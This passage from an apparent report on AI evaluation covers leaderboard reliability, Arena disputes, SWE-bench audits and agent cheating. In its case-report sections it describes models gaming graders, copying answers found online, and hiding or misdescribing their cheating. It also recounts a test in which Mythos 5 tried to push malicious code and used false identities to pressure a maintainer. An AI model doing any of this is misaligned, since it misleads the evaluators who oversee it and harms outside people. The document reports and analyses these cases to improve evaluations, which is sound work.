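reliability = M / (M + BM/b + MA/a + BMA/(ab) + IM/(bi) + E/(abi))

A reliability of 1 means that the test ranks models purely by their general ability, and 0 means that the ranking contains no information about it. The square root of the reliability is the correlation between the models' measured ability and their general ability.

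Suppose a team has 450 runs per model. If it uses 450 tasks from one benchmark and one scaffold, the denominator is 0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30 + (0.77 + 3.29)/450, or about 1.32, and the reliability is 0.46. If it takes 50 tasks from each of nine benchmarks, BM and BMA shrink to a ninth of their size and the denominator falls to 0.81. The table shows these designs and two others with the same number of runs.

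| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 450 tasks, 1 scaffold | 0.46 |
| 1 benchmark, 225 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 0.55 |
| 9 benchmarks, 50 tasks each, 1 scaffold | 0.75 |
| 9 benchmarks, 25 tasks each, 2 scaffolds | 0.83 |

Hardy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine, for the same total number of tasks. Their figure for one benchmark differs slightly because they calculate the reliability for many plausible sets of variances and take the median. With one benchmark and one scaffold, the reliability would reach only 0.46 even with unlimited tasks, because adding tasks reduces only the last two terms, which are already close to zero.

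They also analysed each benchmark separately, using the number of tasks and scaffolds it had in HAL. The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 on Online Mind2Web to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097, on τ-bench, and by only 0.005 on Online Mind2Web.

For complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. The runs are the same, but differences between scaffolds now count as part of what the leaderboard ranks, not as error. The only remaining error is related to the tasks, and averaging over dozens or hundreds of them makes it small. A company buying a finished agent can therefore trust the ranking much more than a developer choosing a model to build on can. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use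 and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so the choice of scaffold can determine which company's model appears to be ahead.

Hardy and colleagues also found that, on all nine benchmarks, HAL's absolute scores were less reliable than its rankings. They consider the data too noisy for any decision based on a model's absolute score.

The same analysis can save money. The full set of HAL runs had cost more than $47,000 by then. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced choice of tasks would give about the same reliability for $19,000, and that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. They checked this by drawing random subsets of tasks. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the rank correlation with the full results averaged 0.93, but models moved by four places on average and a different model came first in about one draw in six. As with the shortened tests in the previous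 section, the subsets share their runs with the full results. This makes the agreement look better than it would with new runs.

### How little is known about scaffolds

The estimates for scaffolds rest on very little data. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, 13 models were tested in only 14 pairs of model and scaffold, so nearly every model had a single scaffold. The 95% interval for the MA standard deviation runs from 0.05 to 0.61. Changing that value alone within its interval can lower the reliability of the design with nine benchmarks and one scaffold from 0.89 to 0.58.

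The scaffolds aren't a random sample either. Most benchmarks compare a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, which is a bigger contrast than a developer choosing between two good scaffolds would face. Kapoor and colleagues dropped one of the three τ-bench scaffolds from their own analysis because its prompt contained items from the test, so some of the apparent scaffold effect on that benchmark may come from contamination.

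The records also contain almost no repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task, so E mixes variation between runs with everything else that is specific to one combination. The analysis can't show how much of the disagreement between scaffolds would also appear between two runs of the same scaffold, although averaging over many tasks removes most of the variation between runs.

Reliability can also be low because the leading models are nearly equal. M is then small, and the models are hard to rank even with a good benchmark. The figures apply to these models on these benchmarks, so a new generation of models would need a new estimate.

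Despite these limits, the advice to use several benchmarks has some outside support. Hardy and colleagues' estimates of general ability had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.79 with scores on four other agent benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of HAL scores. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was clearly larger than chance would produce. The case for adding scaffolds is plausible but rests mainly on the formula.

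### Leaderboards built on human votes

Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, avoids both the benchmark and the grader. The votes measure preference directly, and visitors ask whatever they like, which makes it harder for a model to have seen the questions. The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a rating R such that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

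A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time.

Outsiders can repeat the calculation on the votes that Arena publishes, but nobody can rerun the test with the same visitors and questions, and a model that has left the site can't receive new votes. The ratings also depend on who votes, what they ask and which models developers enter.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the results they chose. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

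Choosing the highest of many scores favours lucky ones. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest of their ratings will on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. That is equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. In its reply, Arena put the effect at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The same rough arithmetic gives 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible. Arena also objected to a simulation in the critique that showed gains of over 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the variance themselves.

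Fresh votes reduce the effect of this kind of luck. Adding 2,000 votes from after the release to 1,000 from before would cut the 22 points to about 7. Fresh votes don't help when a company has found a version that voters really do prefer but doesn't release it. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is true if they want the model that voters prefer. Private testing also gives the companies that do it most more practice at pleasing these particular voters.

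The second complaint was about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 30% between them. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, though ArenaHard's questions also come from Arena.

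Another dispute was mostly about definitions. Arena rejected a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The critique's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its 30% for open-weight models brings the total close to Arena's.

Singh and colleagues also counted 205 models that had stopped appearing in comparisons, of which Arena had officially listed only 47. They asked Arena to publish every private score, limit each company to a few private versions at a time (three, for example), remove open and closed models at equal rates, choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest, and list all removals.

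Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, adopts the last of these. It also marks ratings based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until the model has collected "enough" new votes. An earlier version, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, used a special mark only when more than ten versions were tested in parallel. Companies may still test several private versions, and Arena reports those results only to the company. The policy says that new and leading models appear more often and that reweighting keeps the ratings unbiased. Reweighting can correct for how often each model appears, but not for who votes or how many versions a company tried.

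Ratings can also move while the models stay the same, as later changes show. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began in May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. These chats contain longer and harder questions and more programming. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for the average effect of each bias by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model. These terms do not correct for the change in the mix of questions, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly.

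Arena has since moved partly away from votes. Its leaderboard for agents, which opened in June 2026, uses signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as file downloads, retries and users' corrections. One measure originally scored how quickly an agent recovered after a failed command, so an agent whose commands never failed got no credit. In October, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command and used a model judge to decide what counts as a failure, and many models changed position. These signals cover work that is hard to compare side by side, but Arena again needs to check a judge against people.

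### Reusing logs, and who can still afford to test

Arena's voters work for free, but for agent benchmarks, sharing the full logs is the main way to get more from the money already spent. Hugging Face describes how an AI company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for much the same runs because only a single accuracy figure remains from the earlier ones. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project offers a common format for evaluation results and programs that convert the output of several widely used testing tools into it. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection.

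Hardy and colleagues worked from such records, so they needed no new agent runs. Their main calculations took eight hours on one Apple computer. Logs also contain information that a score leaves out. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their logs and found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The logs also revealed the test items in the τ-bench scaffold.

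Hugging Face's article says that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. It gives no calculation, and the claim doesn't fit its own figures. Using every result twice halves the cost per use, while choosing tasks by difficulty already shortens agent tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The two savings can be combined, and reuse keeps every task. But it can't provide results for a new model or show how consistent an agent is if the original team ran each task only once.

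Sharing logs can also expose the test's answers. HAL encrypts its logs so that programs collecting text for training don't pick them up by accident. Anyone can download the script that decrypts them, so the encryption doesn't stop a developer who wants to train on the test.

New models still need new runs, and many independent testers can't pay for them. One GAIA evaluation can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, costs over $150,000. Hugging Face lists university groups, journalists and government AI safety institutes among those limited by their budgets before their technical ability. If these groups stop testing, most of the reliable figures about models will come from the companies that build them.

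Cost has also limited the HAL leaderboard, whose team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected a bill of about $20,000. By 2026 the team had stopped adding new models to work on measuring reliability. Foundations and Princeton University fund the project, and OpenAI and Google, whose models it ranks, have given it free use of their APIs.

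## Case reports of evaluations that misled their users

The reliability figures for HAL treat every recorded pass or fail as correct. On several widely used tests, many verdicts were wrong, and people found the errors only by reading the test items, grading code or run transcripts.

### OpenAI's two audits

Each task in SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and in 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

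In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

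In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the fault report never mentioned. One task asks for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the original programmer chose, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the report. One fault report describes a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that repaired three errors, so models often failed because they fixed only the reported one.

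The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning correctly identified roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

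OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID. The models' training data clearly included some of the test, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown fewer and milder leaks under the same questioning.

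On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best score went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited that test as well, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways:

- AI agents opened each task's code, ran its tests and studied why models had failed. Access to the code helped them tell a truly incomplete instruction from one that a programmer could clear up by reading nearby files. After several independent repeats, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision.
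- Five experienced engineers judged each task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis. Disagreements went to a further review.

The first review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the second found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Most flaws were of four kinds.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
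|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct solutions fail over a detail the prompt doesn't specify | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | Hidden tests check a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete solutions pass | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. A likely reason is that a missing test doesn't produce an error message for an agent to investigate, as an overly strict test does, so a reviewer has to work out what the tests should have covered.

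Both counts depend on the filter. OpenAI reports no review of the 445 unflagged tasks, so any flaws there are missing from the total. The engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them quicker to find fault. Mixing in a random sample of unflagged tasks would have measured both problems.

The audit also implies that models were passing broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound by the first count and 482 by the engineers' count, so it must have passed at least 56 or 105 broken tasks, respectively. Low-coverage tests probably explain some of these passes, and remembered or looked-up answers may explain others. Broken tasks that every model fails lower all scores equally and don't change the rankings, but tasks that a model can pass only by knowing the answer favour models that have seen it.

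### Cheap tests and correct verdicts

Both benchmarks are flawed because they reuse tests from open-source projects, each written to check a particular change. Benchmark makers choose these tests because they are free, run in minutes and usually give the same result every time. But the programmers who wrote them had no reason to make them accept every correct solution.

Changing the tests can replace one error with another. Looser tests accept more incomplete solutions, while extra tests meant to catch them may reject good solutions that handle some details differently. OpenAI would rather have experienced developers write new tasks and tests specifically for evaluation. It also cites GDPval, a benchmark in which experts write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, but acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources. A less resource-intensive compromise is to keep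 the automatic tests and audit them as OpenAI did, with agents searching for problems first and people checking what they find.

### Passing without doing the task

τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test, has a grader that looks at results. After each conversation, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state. This works when the customer is entitled to a new ticket. When the airline's rules forbid what the customer wants, however, the correct database is often the unchanged one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

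A do-nothing agent passes 38 of every 100 tasks. If a real agent scores 60% and its passes include those 38, it has solved only 22 of the other 62, or 35%. Evaluators can catch this fault by running a do-nothing agent before they publish a test, which costs almost nothing. They can then repair the grader, for example by also requiring the agent to tell the customer that the request is not allowed.

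The same benchmark produced another misleading result on HAL, where one scaffold's prompt contained items from the test. HAL's team found the problem by searching the logs and removed the scaffold from its analysis. The problem was not apparent from the scores alone.

Agents can also exploit a weak grader. In late 2025, CAISI, a centre for AI testing within NIST, searched its old logs for such cases, which it calls grader gaming. On one security test, agents had to use a specific software flaw to make a server stop responding, but the grader checked only whether the server had stopped. GPT-4o flooded the server with data instead of using the flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a fault that made a check in the code fail, but it disabled the check instead. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks in ways like this. The security test's developers have since closed several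 of its loopholes.

### Looking up the answer

A model can also find the answer during the test, even when the items are newer than the model. Keeping test items out of training data doesn't prevent this. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how often it happens on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, Composer 2.5.

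Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without seeing which had passed. In 57% of them, Opus found the official fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's change history, which Cursor's copy of the test still included. 63% of the successful attempts used a fix that Opus had retrieved.

Cursor then repeated the test, removing the history until grading and limiting internet access to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's fell by less than a percentage point.

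Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points, but it would have fallen by about 55 if every success counted in the 63% had depended on a retrieved fix. Opus could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Counting lookups shows how often a model takes the shortcut, but measuring how much the shortcut adds to the score requires a second test without it. That test is also imperfect, because blocking the web blocks manuals that a programmer would normally consult.

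The restrictions changed rankings too. Cursor tested 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from 15th to eighth. Cursor prefers its own private benchmark, so it has some interest in showing that public ones are unreliable. However, its own model lost the most on SWE-Bench Pro.

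Blocking web access is the wrong fix if a company wants to know how well an agent works with everything a programmer normally uses. The evaluators have to decide beforehand whether to allow web access and report that decision with the score.

### Reading the transcripts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. Models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI searches transcripts with a language model, and its staff also review transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. This slows the work down. The search can still miss cases, so AISI treats its counts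 of cheating as lower bounds.

Telling models not to cheat helps but isn't enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and excluding them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, though some of those increases may be due to chance because each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

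Current models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to the public in December 2026. Averaged over 25 scenarios, it reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

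The sample is too small to rank the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the cheating rates Gray Swan found applied to a test with 500 runs, an evaluator would need to find about four cheated runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and more than 300 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone has to check the runs in either case, because even four passes can matter in a close comparison. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

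*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes cheating easier to detect by building shortcuts into programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent has used one. This avoids relying on human readers or a model judge, both of which make mistakes. But the automatic count covers only the planted shortcuts, so it can't replace reading transcripts for ones that nobody expected.

### Public items and secret items

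OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because anyone can read its public tasks, tests and reference solutions. This also means that developers can train models on the answers and that agents with a web browser can look them up. OpenAI suggests protecting published items with passwords and adding canary strings, which are distinctive text that lets developers find and remove test files from their training data. Both measures depend on developers' cooperation, and neither removes copies that people have already posted.

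Another approach is to replace the items regularly with new ones, because a model can't have trained on a problem written after its training ended. But each round costs money to write and check, and its difficulty may differ from the last. When it does, evaluators can compare scores across rounds only by retesting the older models, which becomes impossible once a provider withdraws them. Agents with web access can still look up the solutions if the new items come from public sources that include them.

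The third option is to keep the items secret, as Gray Swan does. NIST began a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes two ways to take part. Researchers can contribute unpublished data and tasks, and NIST tests leading models on them and reports the results. Developers can submit a model, which NIST tests on the whole collection without showing the developers the data. The first tests are for models that handle images as well as text, and cover quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST warns that results on so few datasets can't predict how a model will perform in general.

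Keeping a benchmark secret makes memorised answers less likely, but it also prevents the kind of check that exposed the problems in SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can't see whether the prompts match the tests, whether the answer key is correct or whether the items cover the subject in the title. If 30% of a secret benchmark's tasks were broken, its results table would look just like that of a sound benchmark. Users have to trust the organisation that runs it, which may have commercial ties to the companies whose models it tests.

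Evaluators who keep test items secret can still provide some openness. They can let independent auditors see the items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the share of flawed tasks, or they can release a random sample of items and stop using them. Secret items may not stay secret, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the questions there.

### Realistic tests and contained tests

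A test of dangerous abilities needs to resemble the real situation, or a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks those abilities. It also must not endanger anyone outside the test. In July 2026, AISI had agents try to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers left internet access on because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. The testers also turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

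In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents didn't break out of their test environment, which included internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

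AISI discovered the problem through its general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the test live. It has since begun to add live monitoring and finer controls on network access, to require a justification for any internet access, and to check that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

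Stronger containment can make a test less realistic. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a language model simulated the whole scenario, so nothing the agent did could reach a real person. AISI could safely observe that GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. But the simulation makes it harder to know whether a model would do the same in a real environment.

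In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

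According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models noticed they were being tested. Either explanation would predict a low rate of attacks in the simulation, but only improved training gives a reason to expect a low rate elsewhere.

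### Why cases don't give a rate

Cases like these become public because something went wrong, so they can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. For example, the 59.4% figure for flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them.

Published cheating rates can also have different denominators. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% of passes that involved cheating with two earlier audits of a security benchmark, which found 0.3% and 3.4%. The 0.3% is a share of all logs, including failed attempts, while the other two figures are shares of successful attempts. The audits also covered different models, so the figures don't show how much cheating has increased.

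In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs had been independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 11% to 35%. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the true uncertainty is larger, even for the same test under the same conditions.

A large number of transcripts doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during misconfigured tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. A smaller search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. Dividing four by 481 million would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because the larger collection deliberately included many tests unrelated to hacking.

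A team can estimate the rate of cheating on its own test by having people read a random sample of transcripts. If they read 100 successful runs and find no cheating, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate still extends to 3.7%, and the true rate could be higher if the readers missed some cases.

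## Surveys of practice and published guidance

Most research papers that use a model judge report no comparison with human graders. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) looked for such comparisons in 14,171 papers published at four language-technology conferences from 2020 to 2025. Three open models read each paper and recorded whether it used a model judge and whether people graded the outputs. A fourth model then checked their answers against the text.

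The analysis covers the 3,334 papers on tasks that produce ordinary prose, such as dialogue, translation and summarising. It leaves out tasks like programming, where a program can check the answer. The share of papers using a model judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human raters fell from 51% in 2020 to 43%. In total, 254 papers compared the model's judgments with human ones.

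| Papers counted | Number | Share that compared judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| All text-generation papers | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Papers with a model judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| Papers with both a judge and human raters | 433 | 58.7% |

In quoting this result, Vaugrante and Hagendorff mistakenly say that fewer than 8% of the studies that use a judge check it. The 8% is a share of all the papers, four fifths of which had no judge to check. Among the papers that used a judge, the share is 37%. It was about 35% for 2025 alone, so checking the judge isn't becoming more common.

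Researchers read 90 of the 433 papers and agreed with the model on 89% of them about whether a comparison existed. Even if all the model's errors were in the same direction, the 37% would lie between 30% and 44%. Many of the missing comparisons would have taken little extra work. In 76% of the 179 papers that used both kinds of grader without comparing them, both scored at least one of the same qualities. If they graded the same outputs, comparing them would have required only a calculation.

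A paper that doesn't compare its judge with human raters may still use a good judge, and some researchers rely on earlier papers that tested the same one. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) object in *LLJ Cards* that a judge tested on one task needs testing again on the next. Yang and colleagues' results support this objection. In 70 papers that people read in full, judges agreed fairly well with human raters on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was about 0.4 or lower. This may be partly because current models nearly always write fluently, so scores vary little and the correlation is lower.

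After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to use human raters as papers without one, so model judges haven't simply replaced people.

### How product teams test

Companies rarely publish their evaluations, so researchers learn about them through interviews and questionnaires. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on other companies' models. The interviewees worked in fields such as healthcare, law and education, at organisations ranging from fewer than five employees to more than 500. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and all took place between February and May 2025.

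Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, 15 worked with subject experts, and 12 began with what they called vibe checks, trying the product informally to see how it felt. Thirteen had some automatic tests, but only three used a model judge. That last figure is probably out of date, because researchers took up model judges quickly that same year. The sample is also small and came partly from the interviewers' own networks, so it is better evidence of which practices exist than of how common they are.

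Larger companies had similar habits. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a Microsoft study by Nahar and colleagues, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, which found that only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms and 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc.

Several interviewees had scores they couldn't act on, because a low score didn't show whether the fault lay in the prompt, the document search or the model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons had the same weakness. A researcher working on legal software explained that an answer can go wrong in several specific ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't distinguish them. One team avoided the problem by tying every test to a written requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed.

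Watching users also changed what counted as a failure. At a company that makes voice systems for cars, engineers saw the model do something only roughly related to a request and called it a bug, but the user was delighted and thought it had done exactly what was asked.

### Criteria that change during grading

Fourteen of the 19 people described turning a vague quality into criteria they could check. "Useful", for example, became "saves money or improves quality". They often found these criteria by reading outputs. One person kept a list of what was wrong with each lesson story that felt bad and later gave the list to a model as grading criteria. Another tried prompts informally to learn what to look for, then generated a spreadsheet of answers for users to rate.

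Raters may therefore change their standards partway through, which researchers call criteria drift. The interviews show how this can arise but don't measure how many verdicts it changes.

Even a small drift in the labelling standard can make a calibration set unreliable. Suppose the summarising team labels 200 summaries. It passes 80 of the first 100, then notices that some summaries give the wrong contract date and starts failing them, and passes 60 of the second 100. The combined pass rate of 70% is not the pass rate under either standard. If the two halves are equally good, a judge that applies the new standard perfectly will disagree with about 20 of the first 100 labels, so its measured agreement over the whole set will be only about 90%. The team has to relabel the first half.

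A pilot avoids most of this work. The team reads some outputs, revises its criteria until they stop changing, and then labels a fresh sample. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend such a pilot and ask teams to report whether they changed the criteria during it and how they decided to stop. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also accepts that a rubric may need revising after the first outputs, but it treats preregistration (fixing and approving the plan before the test) as best practice. A team can do both only if it uses different items for the revisions and the final test.

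Using separate items for each stage makes the final score less precise. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five items for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. A team with 500 items would have 100 to 150 left for the final score, and its margin of error on a score of 70% would be 7 to 9 points, compared with 4 points if it used all 500. The Network adds that the number of items in each set matters more than the percentage, so a team with a large test can tune on a much smaller share.

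### Programs, judges and people in layers

Advice on how to combine graders is fairly consistent. The Network describes automatic grading as a good screening tool alongside regular human review. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) suggests that model judges can show early where scarce experts are needed. Both views fit a layered arrangement in which programs check every output, a model judge grades whatever needs reading, and people grade a random sample and the cases on which judges disagree. A small version of this evaluation runs after every change to the product, and the full version runs before a release.

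To estimate the cost of the full version for 10,000 summaries, we assume that programs reject 1,000 of them for faults such as excessive length. Two different judges read the other 9,000, using 3,000 tokens per verdict at $1 per million tokens, and disagree on 5%. A person takes five minutes per summary at $60 an hour, or $5 per judgement, which is the figure Saha and colleagues assumed.

| Step | Verdicts | Price each | Cost |
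|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks | 10,000 | almost nothing | about $0 |
| Two model judges | 18,000 | $0.003 | $54 |
| People, disputed summaries | 450 | $5 | $2,250 |
| People, random sample of the rest | 300 | $5 | $1,500 |
| Total | | | $3,804 |

Having people read all 10,000 would cost $50,000 and take 833 hours, compared with about 63 hours with the layered approach. Human reading still accounts for almost 99% of the layered approach's cost, so a cheaper judge would save very little.

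The saving from using model judges instead of human raters depends on how long the outputs take to read. Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid their raters £9.95 an hour, and a batch of 50 short sentences took about ten minutes. At that rate, one human rating for each of 10,000 sentences costs about £330, so a team might reasonably skip the model judges.

These figures also exclude the cost of running the product. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, 10,000 agent runs would cost $18,400 before grading.

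A random sample of summaries can correct the overall score more precisely than a plan that has people read every disputed one. Suppose that where the judges agree, people overrule them on 8% of summaries, 6% because the judges were too lenient and 2% because they were too strict. The 300 random readings then correct the score to within about 2.7 points. If the team instead used all 750 human readings on a random sample of the 9,000 and corrected one judge's verdicts, the margin would be about 2.0 points, assuming that judge is right on half of the disputed cases. Reading the disputed cases is worthwhile when each verdict matters or when the team is looking for faults to fix.

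The team also has to keep the two groups separate in its calculations. On the disputed summaries alone, this judge would appear to be right half the time, even though its accuracy on all 9,000 is about 90%.

The small version could use 200 summaries and no human judges. Judging the summaries costs at most $1.20 per change, or $120 for a hundred changes. If the old and new versions get different marks on 15% of summaries, the margin of error on the difference is 5.4 points, so this test catches only large drops. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it will also flag about five of every hundred harmless changes.

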